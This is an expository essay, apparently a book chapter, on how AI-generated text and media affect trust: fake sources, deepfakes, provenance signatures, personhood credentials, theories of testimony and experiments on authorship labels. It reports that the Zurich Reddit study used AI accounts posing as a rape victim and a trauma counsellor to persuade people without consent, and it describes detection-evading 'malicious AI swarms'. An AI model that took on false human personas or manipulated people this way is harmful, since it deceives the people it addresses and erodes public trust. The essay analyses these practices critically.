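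Impostors can also use the names of people who aren't famous. In October 2026, a fake video showed a man claiming to be Zyon Lewis, a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The real Lewis said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026). Most viewers had never heard Lewis speak, so they had nothing to compare the video with.

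When someone invents a source, there is no real person to call and nobody to complain about the misuse of their name. In 2025, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard because they appeared to be AI-generated fiction (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*). The name had appeared in six American and British publications, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*.

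The *Wired* article was about couples who got married in online spaces such as the game Minecraft, and it quoted several people who do not appear to exist. The prose had been good enough to publish. *Wired* became suspicious because of something outside the text, an unusual payment request, as Tobitt explains in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*.

*Business Insider* removed two personal essays, one about having a first child at 45. An editor can phone the people quoted in a news feature, but for a personal essay the editor must rely almost entirely on the author's word. The essay counts as testimony only if it has an author whom readers can hold accountable for it. MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* notes that it was still unclear whether Blanchard was a real person.

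Readers had never heard of Blanchard, so they mostly relied on the publications to have checked her. Her articles therefore reduced trust in *Wired* more than in any individual. They probably also made editors warier of unknown freelancers, who already lack a track record.

### One author behind many accounts

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum has 3.8 million members, and the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Their false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

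The moderators told members about the experiment in late April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm and could not feasibly have run the study if they had disclosed the AI. They also said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication.

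One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it mattered that an AI had written the comments, since any effect came from the words and everyone on the forum used a pseudonym. This is Yudkowsky's point about arguments and their authors, and it holds for comments that only set out an argument. It does not hold for a comment that begins "I am a black man", because the reader is accepting a report of an experience that nobody had. Another reader wrote that changing one's mind online depends on a sense of talking to a real person, and that anyone who felt the same way would become impossible to persuade if AI accounts became common.

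The Zurich team wanted to know whether AI comments could persuade people. Someone with worse motives could use the same kind of account to make an opinion look popular. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a proposal and 30 per cent of them support it. An operator who adds 400 supportive accounts raises apparent support to 50 per cent, and one who adds 600 raises it to 56 per cent. Readers who think the accounts belong to separate people will also give their agreement far too much weight, because they all repeat one operator's opinion, which should count only once.

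*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about a more capable version of this. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older bots were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm can vary its slang and posting times, join a community for months and test which messages work.

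These are predictions, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. But in the best measurement they cite, of Russia's Twitter operation during the 2016 American election, researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that it depended on human workers, who limited its scale and speed. AI removes that limit, but more posts won't necessarily change more minds, particularly if they reach the same small audience.

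People's suspicion of AI may protect them less when AI agents make up much of a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) had people and AI agents communicate in pairs over 40 rounds, and the groups tended to settle on a shared way of describing something. People were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. Agreeing on a description is much easier than changing a political opinion, so the result may not apply to political persuasion.

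### Whether readers can tell who wrote a text

That suspicion is useful only if people suspect the right accounts. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested this with 252 people in Britain. They took questions about diabetes and back pain from a Reddit forum where moderators verify the medical professionals, and paired each question with a professional's reply and a reply by ChatGPT. Each participant read three replies, all about the same medical condition, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one.

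Participants averaged 1.42 correct answers out of three for diabetes and 2.02 for back pain, compared with 1.5 expected from guessing. Half of them had received training with annotated examples of AI text, and about half had diabetes or back pain themselves or lived with someone who did. Neither training nor experience had a detectable effect.

Participants' explanations suggest why the topics differed. Twenty-nine comments mentioned emotion in the AI's advice on diabetes, but only one did for back pain, where readers more often found the AI generic or formal. One participant advised it to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". People were looking for warmth and personal detail, which an AI can supply. There were only three questions for each condition, so the difference may be due more to those particular replies than to the illnesses.

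The researchers used replies from GPT-3.5 and removed its disclaimers about not being a doctor. That model is several generations old, and replies from current models would probably be harder to spot. The result is consistent with the cover letter experiment, in which recruiters did no better than chance. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had already found that people failed to recognise AI-written personal profiles, partly because they relied on misleading clues such as grammar.

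Even the score for back pain, about 67 per cent, would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of using AI. If readers are right 67 per cent of the time about both AI and human text, and AI writes 10 per cent of the posts in a forum, a reader who judges a post to be by AI will be right only about 18 per cent of the time. The other 82 per cent of her accusations will be against real people, some of them ill and asking for help.

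### Genuine records dismissed as fake

People also falsely claim that real recordings are fake. On 12 March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the war with Iran. In a blurred still, an optical illusion made one hand appear to have six fingers, and people concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead. One post claiming this drew nearly five million views, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust*.

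Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes how each attempt to settle the question failed. Netanyahu's team released a video of him in a café, holding up his hands and joking about the rumours. Viewers then pointed to coffee that didn't move and stains that disappeared at a cut. In a third video, they noticed a ring visible in some frames and not in others. Grok, the social network X's chatbot, labelled the footage fake, as did some X users in the notes they write to correct misleading posts. Three independent teams of experts analysed the café video and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation.

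The doubters examined the videos badly, but they had some reason to find them inconclusive. A government that wanted to hide its leader's death would release a convincing video. Suppose a doubter thinks the government would do so 90 per cent of the time if Netanyahu were dead, and always if he were alive. The video then favours his being alive by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Two more videos add almost nothing, because a government willing to fake the first would fake the others too. A foreign reporter's account of meeting him would have been better evidence, since Netanyahu's office couldn't produce that by itself.

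People sometimes call a damaging record of themselves fake. In 2018, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of objects falling from a White House window had "got to be fake", although the White House had seemed to confirm hours earlier that it was real. According to Newsday, he added that if something very bad happened, he might "have to just blame AI".

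### Whether calling a true report fake works

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and misleading. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

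In February 2021 and again in November 2022, the researchers compared these statements with saying nothing. The table gives the gains in support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

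In 2021, 44 per cent of people who read the text reports opposed a politician who said nothing, compared with 32 to 34 per cent for one who called the story false. This large benefit from a one-sentence denial mostly disappeared when people could watch the politician make the remark, and in another experiment a fact-check could eliminate it.

Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation didn't consistently reduce belief in the story, although the name "liar's dividend" suggests they would. Some participants may have believed the story and still rewarded the politician for fighting back. A claim of misinformation worked better than an apology, but the researchers say only that it was at least as effective as a plain denial. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so fear of AI may account for little of the gain. The claims also didn't lower trust in the media generally.

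A later experiment suggests that video offers less protection than these results imply. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 people recruited in Germany in early 2024 watched a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring his or her words, and were told that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 for leadership when they claimed the clip was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the false claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

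The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the apology may have lowered ratings, rather than the deepfake claim raising them. The researchers' analysis partly supports this explanation, because suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether people have become more willing to dismiss video since 2022.

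*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. The experiments support a narrower concern, that a politician can gain from calling a particular report fake, especially a written one. A single such false claim did not make people trust the media less in either study.

### Signed records of origin

People can guess less if files carry proof of where they came from. The best-known system is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Provenance is the record of who or what produced a text, image or recording and how it was altered. For a photograph, the standard works roughly as follows:

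1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the device and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record of each change.
5. A viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the file since the last signature.

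A valid signature shows that a particular signer vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. Someone can use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, or stage an event in front of it. Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything. An AI company can sign its images as AI-generated, which helps honest users, but a forger will use a program that adds no such signature.

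The most common failure is that the record goes missing, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it when users upload a file. How much a missing record should count against a photograph depends on what share of genuine photographs have one. Suppose no fakes carry a camera's signature, and a viewer thinks a photograph is equally likely to be genuine or fake before she checks for one. If she finds no signature, her estimate that the photograph is genuine should fall only to 49 per cent if 5 per cent of genuine photographs are signed, but to 5 per cent if 95 per cent are.

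As more people adopt the standard, not using it becomes a greater disadvantage. A protester may have a phone too old to support it, or may remove the record of origin because the time, place and device could lead the police to her. The standard doesn't require photographers to give their names and lets people remove some details, but each detail they remove leaves viewers with less to check.

Signatures help most when people trust the real source and fear an impostor. A foreign minister who could have checked whether a voicemail came from Rubio's own account would have had little to worry about. Signatures would have helped Netanyahu less, because nobody doubted that his office had released the videos, and a signature from the office would have confirmed only that. A signature from the camera might have persuaded people who trusted its manufacturer more than they trusted the Israeli government.

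### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential concerns an account, unlike a signed record, which concerns a file. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a valid credential without revealing her name. Cryptography gives her one pseudonym on each site, so she can't use the credential to open fifty accounts on the same site, and two sites can't link her accounts.

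The credential certifies that an account belongs to a person and limits how many accounts she can have. It doesn't certify that she wrote the posts, since she can paste in AI-written text. She can also lend or sell the credential, a thief can take it, and someone who qualifies with several issuers may get more than one. The operator who needed 400 accounts to fake an even split could rent 400 credentials at $25 each for $10,000. A well-funded campaign could afford that, but it would also have to trust 400 people not to reveal the scheme. Schroeder and colleagues likewise say that defences should aim to make manipulation harder and riskier rather than impossible.

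The two tools help with different failures:

| Failure | Signed record | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| Real person impersonated | Helps if the recipient can recognise the real person's signature | Hardly helps, since the impostor is also a person |
| Invented expert | Hardly helps, since the inventor can sign too | Shows that someone exists, but not what they know |
| One author with many accounts | Hardly helps | Limits the number of accounts |
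| Genuine record dismissed | Helps if doubters trust the signer | Doesn't help |

Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but list its drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Issuers could use fingerprints or iris scans instead, but people can't change their fingerprints or irises if someone steals the data. Rules that require real names may deter bots, but they endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people post anonymously once they have proved they are human.

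An anonymous credential would protect a whistleblower from her readers, but perhaps not from the issuer. Even if the cryptography hides her posts from the government that issues credentials, that government can refuse her one. If websites block or hide accounts without a credential, the refusal can silence her. Having several independent issuers reduces this danger, but also makes it easier for one person to collect several credentials.

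Neither tool shows that a claim is true. In the earlier example, perfect proof of origin would remove every impostor and raise the chance that a message is right from 65 to 95 per cent, but no higher, because the source itself is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the source were right only 30 per cent of the time, the same would be true of its authenticated messages. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that, in Texas, a conservative group released AI-generated advertisements that distorted what Talarico had said and what he stood for. The advertisements were misleading even though everyone could know who had released them.

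### Whether deepfakes threaten knowledge from recordings

Philosophers disagree about how much people lose when they can no longer take recordings at face value. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. They settle disputes, as when a tape shows that a politician lied about what he said. They also keep people honest, because anyone who speaks in public knows that a recording might contradict them later. She fears that convincing fakes will weaken both effects.

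Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that a video is informative to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a politician's outburst would produce a video 50 per cent of the time, and a realistic video would exist 0.5 per cent of the time without any outburst. The likelihood ratio is 100. If easy fakery raises the second figure to 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 10. A viewer who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of an outburst should then raise that estimate to 34 per cent after seeing the video, instead of 84. Even if nobody is fooled, a perfectly rational viewer learns less from a genuine video.

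Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that recordings never guaranteed anything by themselves. People could rely on them because photographers, editors and broadcasters followed rules about how to make and use them, and risked their reputations if they broke those rules. Photographers have manipulated pictures since the nineteenth century, when some sold portraits with added ghosts, yet photographs remained useful as evidence. He does not deny that deepfakes cause harm, but he thinks that people who expect a catastrophe overlook these social practices and so rely too much on technology for a solution.

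This reply is consistent with Fallis's ratio. If a careful newspaper publishes a video, the chance that it is fake depends mainly on how well the newspaper checks, and cheap software changes that chance only a little. The Netanyahu case also partly supports Habgood-Coote. The experts who examined the café video reached the right answer, and many of the people who rejected it had relied on amateur inspection and a chatbot's answer instead of expert practice.

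His reply is weaker for recordings by strangers. A bystander who films a policeman beating someone has no reputation to lose, and viewers may know nothing about her. Her video used to count as evidence anyway, because she could hardly have faked it. This allowed unknown witnesses to contradict powerful institutions, and easy fakery damages this part of Rini's backstop most. Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about Palestinian documentation of war, argues that people already called such evidence staged before AI, which has given them new language for doing so.

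New practices can restore some of that weight, as Habgood-Coote would expect. Chowdhury reports that human rights groups now have experts verify footage before anyone challenges it, because they assume someone will call it AI-generated. Verification takes time and specialists, and a witness whose video never reaches such a group still has only her own word that it is real.

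## Who vouches for machine-written text and how readers respond to it

The bystander's word is still some reason to believe her, because people can question her and blame her if she lied. Readers of a paragraph written by a language model may have nobody to question or blame. How much that matters depends on why anyone's word is a reason to believe a claim, and philosophers give two main answers.

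### Testimony as evidence and as assurance

The older answer is that testimony is a kind of evidence. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought people trust witnesses only because they have found that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. On this view, a patient believes both her doctor and a thermometer because she has found that they are usually right.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, illustrates reductionism, the strict form of this view, with a report that the main road is closed. If the report comes from a friend who is usually right, the hearer has positive reasons to believe him. If it comes from a new neighbour, she has no evidence that he is reliable, so reductionists think her belief would not be justified even if she has no reason to distrust him. Anti-reductionists think it would be justified as long as she has no such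 reason.

The other answer is that testimony is an assurance. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Suppose a patient glimpses a note in her file where her doctor has written that drug B is safe. She has evidence of what he thinks, but he hasn't told her anything. If he tells her the drug is safe, she can ask for his reasons and blame him if he was careless.

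A common objection is that someone listening at the door hears the same words and seems to have just as good a reason to believe them, though the doctor gave her no assurance. This suggests that the assurance view is better at explaining whom the patient can blame than why the claim is likely to be true. But the two are connected, because a speaker who expects blame has a motive to be careful.

The two views differ on text that no person vouches for. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of questions about drug interactions correctly and a tired doctor answers 85 per cent correctly. If testimony is just evidence, a patient should prefer the chatbot. If it is an assurance, the chatbot hasn't told her anything, and she is reading its output as she would read a thermometer. She may still be wise to use it, but nobody has promised her that this answer is right. If the doctor copies the chatbot's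 answer into an email and signs it, he makes her that promise, whether or not he read the answer.

DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts under the right conditions but not credible testifiers of the ordinary kind. One possible reason to separate the two comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that a hearer should trust a speaker only if the best explanation of the statement is that the speaker is competent and sincere. People can test a model's competence, but it is unclear what its sincerity would consist of.

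### The essay "LLM-generated text is not testimony"

The best-known case against passing off a model's text as one's own draws on the idea of assurance. It appeared in November 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, begins with an objection. If two people think differently but publish identical texts, readers see only the text, so the thinking behind it seems not to matter. TsviBT replies that how people should interpret a text, and how they should treat whoever published it, depends on what produced it. The argument then has four steps:

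1. Readers care about the thinking behind words, perhaps more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, a language model's text has no such thinking behind it.
3. Such text therefore cannot do what human writing does in communication.
4. People should therefore not share it as though someone had written it, and readers are unwise to read it as though someone had.

TsviBT points out that even a false sentence can be worth reading if its writer was struggling to express something new, because a reader may work out what she meant. A language model that smooths the sentence removes the signs of that struggle.

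The essay also argues that speakers risk their reputation when they assert something. Readers keep track of whom to trust on each subject, such as mathematics or handling emotions, and adjust these opinions as people turn out to be right or wrong. Someone who publishes a model's text under his own name, and then dismisses an error in it as mere AI output, is trying to keep the credit for his successes while avoiding blame for his mistakes.

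Readers also need an author they can question, because they may want to know what she considered and rejected, or where she heard a claim. In TsviBT's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, the two accusations have a single source, and David can find this out only by asking. A model blends its sources without naming them, so a claim that began with one person can look like common knowledge.

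TsviBT argues against posting a model's text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, he doesn't know that it is true. If he has investigated it, he could write something better himself. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that he could write something better is the weakest of these, because someone can investigate a question well and still write badly, or be writing in a second language.

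Commenters mostly disputed the claim that no thinking lies behind a model's text. One pointed out that GPT-5 can write code, correct its own mistakes and look up what it doesn't know. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. TsviBT adds that the text would not be the poster's own testimony even if models had minds. Another commenter observed that a human ghostwriter's text can mislead readers about the poster's thoughts in the same way. Ghostwriters, however, cost too much for this to have been common.

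### Checkable claims, signatures and mixed authorship

People read much text only for information they can check. One commenter on the essay imagined a post giving a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, and another collecting Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can verify the number by computer, so it would be just as valuable if a model had produced it. If a model had produced the accounts, they would be as worthless as the invented life stories on Reddit.

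Most posts combine checkable claims with personal reports. A doctor's article on drug B might include a calculation that readers can repeat and a remark that few of her patients complained of side effects. A model can do the calculation without any loss to readers, as long as it is correct, but the remark needs to come from the doctor herself.

A person can also take responsibility for words she didn't write, as politicians do with speeches. The assurance view supports this, since it is about who answers for a claim rather than who composed it. A signature identifies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't prove that the signer checked the text. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes an American case in which an expert witness, Professor Hancock, submitted a signed report drafted with a language model's help. It cited two articles that did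 not exist and misattributed a third. The court excluded his testimony and reminded the lawyers that they had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the accuracy of what they filed.

Suppose a model gets one claim in ten wrong. A careful reviewer corrects four errors in five, leaving 2 per cent of the claims wrong, and one who skims corrects one in five, leaving 8 per cent. If three in ten signers are careful and the rest skim, about 6 per cent of the claims in signed texts are wrong. Readers can't tell the two kinds of signer apart, so how far they should trust a signature depends on how many signers check carefully. Penalties like the court's help because they give more signers a reason to check.

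Many texts also have mixed authorship. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of a model's text. A LessWrong user called Buck wrote a post with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. It included a remark about the time he had spent online as a teenager, and one commenter worried about such first-person claims. Buck then published his original draft, which contained the remark word for word, something readers couldn't have known from the finished post.

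The blogger Willison (2026) writes a sentence himself if it expresses an opinion or uses the word "I", but he lets a model update the documentation for his software. He then deletes any sentence that gives a reason for a design choice, because the model made the reason up. Readers therefore don't have to rely on a model for claims that only Willison can confirm, however much of the rest it wrote.

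### LessWrong's rules

TsviBT's essay influenced the forum's rules. LessWrong had previously told authors who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the last requirement amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced inconsistently. The new policy lets authors publish a model's text if they put it in a marked block that names the model. Three kinds of text have to go in a block:

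- text that a model wrote
- text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited
- text that a model wrote and a person edited

Light editing by a model is exempt, and so is text that a person wrote using facts or arguments that a model found. The moderators worry about an author who, when asked why she is so confident of a claim, has to admit that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it. They add that a model's edits often change the meaning of a text in ways its author doesn't notice. Neither concern requires them to decide whether models think.

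The exemption for research shows that the policy mainly protects readers' ability to tell what an author thinks. One commenter cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about whether it had written the sentences. Knowing whether a model supplied the facts is often more useful for judging whether a post is true.

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule could cover his own posts. He dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style and then edits the result. He proposed that authors should only have to declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but said that people, including some of the forum's most respected users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. The moderators decided that Nanda's posts were fine, partly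 because their detection software had not flagged them.

The EA Forum (2026), where people discuss how to do the most good, had the same trouble with declarations. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some who had used AI only for research added needless disclosures, while low-effort posts opened with claims that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Anyone can make such a claim without doing the work, so it is weak evidence. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels, ranging from none to "~Entirely AI Written". These are harder to fake, but they don't show who will answer for the text, because an author who has checked every sentence gets the same label as one who has read none of them.

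### When readers have little source to judge

Kubsch (2026) argues in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that people who ask a chatbot a question must judge the answer mostly by its content, a shift Kubsch calls "forced rather than preferred". With a human speaker, they could consider who the person is, what the person stands to gain, how often the person has been right and where the person heard the claim. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the chatbot can name, and nobody signs it or stakes a reputation on it. If it cites references, a fabricated one looks the same as a real one. The only remaining cue about the source is its fluent, confident manner, which developers have trained the model to adopt because readers like it.

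Judging the content can be hard too. Kubsch imagines a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. If the chatbot answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject this. But it might answer that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is also wrong, because the ball regains that energy as it falls, but the terminology is correct and the student may not see the flaw.

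Kubsch thinks that readers who can't judge a chatbot's answer by its content imagine that it came from an expert who fits its tone and their idea of how scientists sound. A student who can't judge a chatbot's answer about gravity should leave the question open or take the answer to someone who can check it.

Kubsch goes a little too far in treating the source as uninformative. He cites an audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. A patient can use that rate, as she would a pregnancy test's error rate, to decide how far to trust chatbots in general, but she can't use it to identify the unsafe answers. A doctor might hesitate when a question is outside his field, but a chatbot can sound equally sure of its good and bad answers. To find the bad ones, she has to examine the content or ask someone else.

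### The same text under different labels

Published text often comes with a source, even if only a label saying whether a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers have tested the effects of such labels by putting different ones on the same text.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to tradition. Each participant saw all the comments under one of four labels, or with no label, rated how logical they were from 1 to 5, and afterwards rated their trust in the commenter.

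| Label | Logic of the fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged about 3.8, with little difference between labels. People were no harsher on fallacies labelled as AI-written than on unlabelled ones, but they were much more lenient when they thought a person had written them. They also finished about three minutes sooner under the two labels that put the human first, which suggests that they read less critically.

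The order of the words mattered because participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI's ideas polished by a person. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

This effect may be smaller outside the study. The human label raised ratings of fallacies by almost a full point on a five-point scale, but sources usually have modest effects on persuasion. Participants also read instructions about the labels first and saw far more fallacies than they normally would.

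For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, first released in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

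A smaller experiment tested false labels. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, had 30 university students consider eight public issues, four of which required some knowledge of chemistry. For each issue, students gave an opinion, read five short texts by people or AI, and then were told where the texts came from. For half of the issues, the researchers labeled AI text as human and human text as AI.

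Students changed their opinions less often when the sources were false. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about the effect of labels because the false sources were always attached to the same four issues. Students may have held firmer views on banning TikTok than on AI-generated art. The interviews afterwards were more informative, showing that no student had noticed any sign of AI writing in the texts and that even those studying chemistry or related fields had assumed the stated sources were correct.

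In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three unlabelled AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one made vague claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one said that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways. The students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.30 out of 7 and the other two at 3.73 and 3.36. They then said who they thought had created the dialogue. Those who thought AI was involved had given an average rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 from those who thought it was a conversation between two people.

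Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that labels showing AI authorship should not be a main safeguard against misinformation. Their data can't establish this, because they asked the students about authorship only after the ratings, and the students may not have thought about it until then. A label at the top of the page would have raised the question before they read anything. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a real difference of half a point. The study does show that these students could distinguish good content from bad to some extent without a label.

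### The cost of admitting AI use

Labels can also affect how readers see the person who used the AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). Participants judged professors, managers and others who did or did not disclose that they had used AI in their work, and placed less trust in those who disclosed it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and across different wordings. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

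This gives people who use AI a reason to hide it, particularly if they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose an author loses 10 points of trust if she discloses her use of AI and 20 if she is caught hiding it. If she cares only about being trusted, she should stay silent whenever she thinks her chance of being caught is below 50 per cent. Forums that depend on voluntary disclosure therefore penalise their most honest members, unless they catch hidden use often enough to make hiding it riskier than disclosing it.

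### Why the results diverge

These experiments measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether AI labels matter. A patient who learns that her doctor used a chatbot to draft his advice may think less of him but still find the advice sound and take drug B. She has learned something about his effort but very little about the drug. Li and colleagues saw a similar split within individuals. All three students who said they disliked AI text also admitted it had helped them decide.

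| What people judged | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Schilke and Reimann | Less trust after disclosing AI use |
| The person | Nahar and colleagues | More trust under labels that put the human first |
| The text | Nahar and colleagues | Fallacies seemed more logical under those labels, while sound comments did not |
| The text | Gallegos and colleagues | No clear effect on perceived accuracy |
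| The text | Rządeczka and colleagues | No link with beliefs about authorship |
| Their own opinion on the issue | Gallegos and colleagues | No clear effect |

Nahar and colleagues found that labels affected how people rated a text, but Gallegos and colleagues did not. The quality of the texts may explain the difference. Labels made no difference to ratings of Nahar and colleagues' sound comments, and Gallegos and colleagues used arguments meant to persuade, without planting fallacies in them. Labels may matter mainly when a text contains mistakes that a more suspicious reader would notice. If so, the label to be careful with is "written by a human", since it made people less suspicious.

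The effect of a source label also depends on which sources are compared, as it did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert model and the human as a policy expert, which gave readers little reason to believe one more than the other.

### Language models as readers

People now also use language models to evaluate text, so it matters whether sources influence the models. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings barely depended on whether the label named a human or an AI.

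The models' consistency did not make them better judges than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two models, though some models may use less of the scale. All three did better than people who saw the human label, whose gap was about half a point. So removing the label would have helped these readers at least as much as consulting a model.

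Other information about a source can also bias models. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral. The researchers presented each statement without a source or attributed it to another AI or a person of a stated nationality, and collected 192,000 ratings in total.

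The four models largely agreed with one another when the statements had no source. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, so Western developers' suspicion of China can't alone explain the bias.

The two studies are compatible because they used different cues and asked different questions. An argument's wording is enough to settle whether it commits a fallacy, but assumptions about the speaker can more easily affect agreement with a political statement. Being told that an author is human also reveals much less about them than being told their nationality. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

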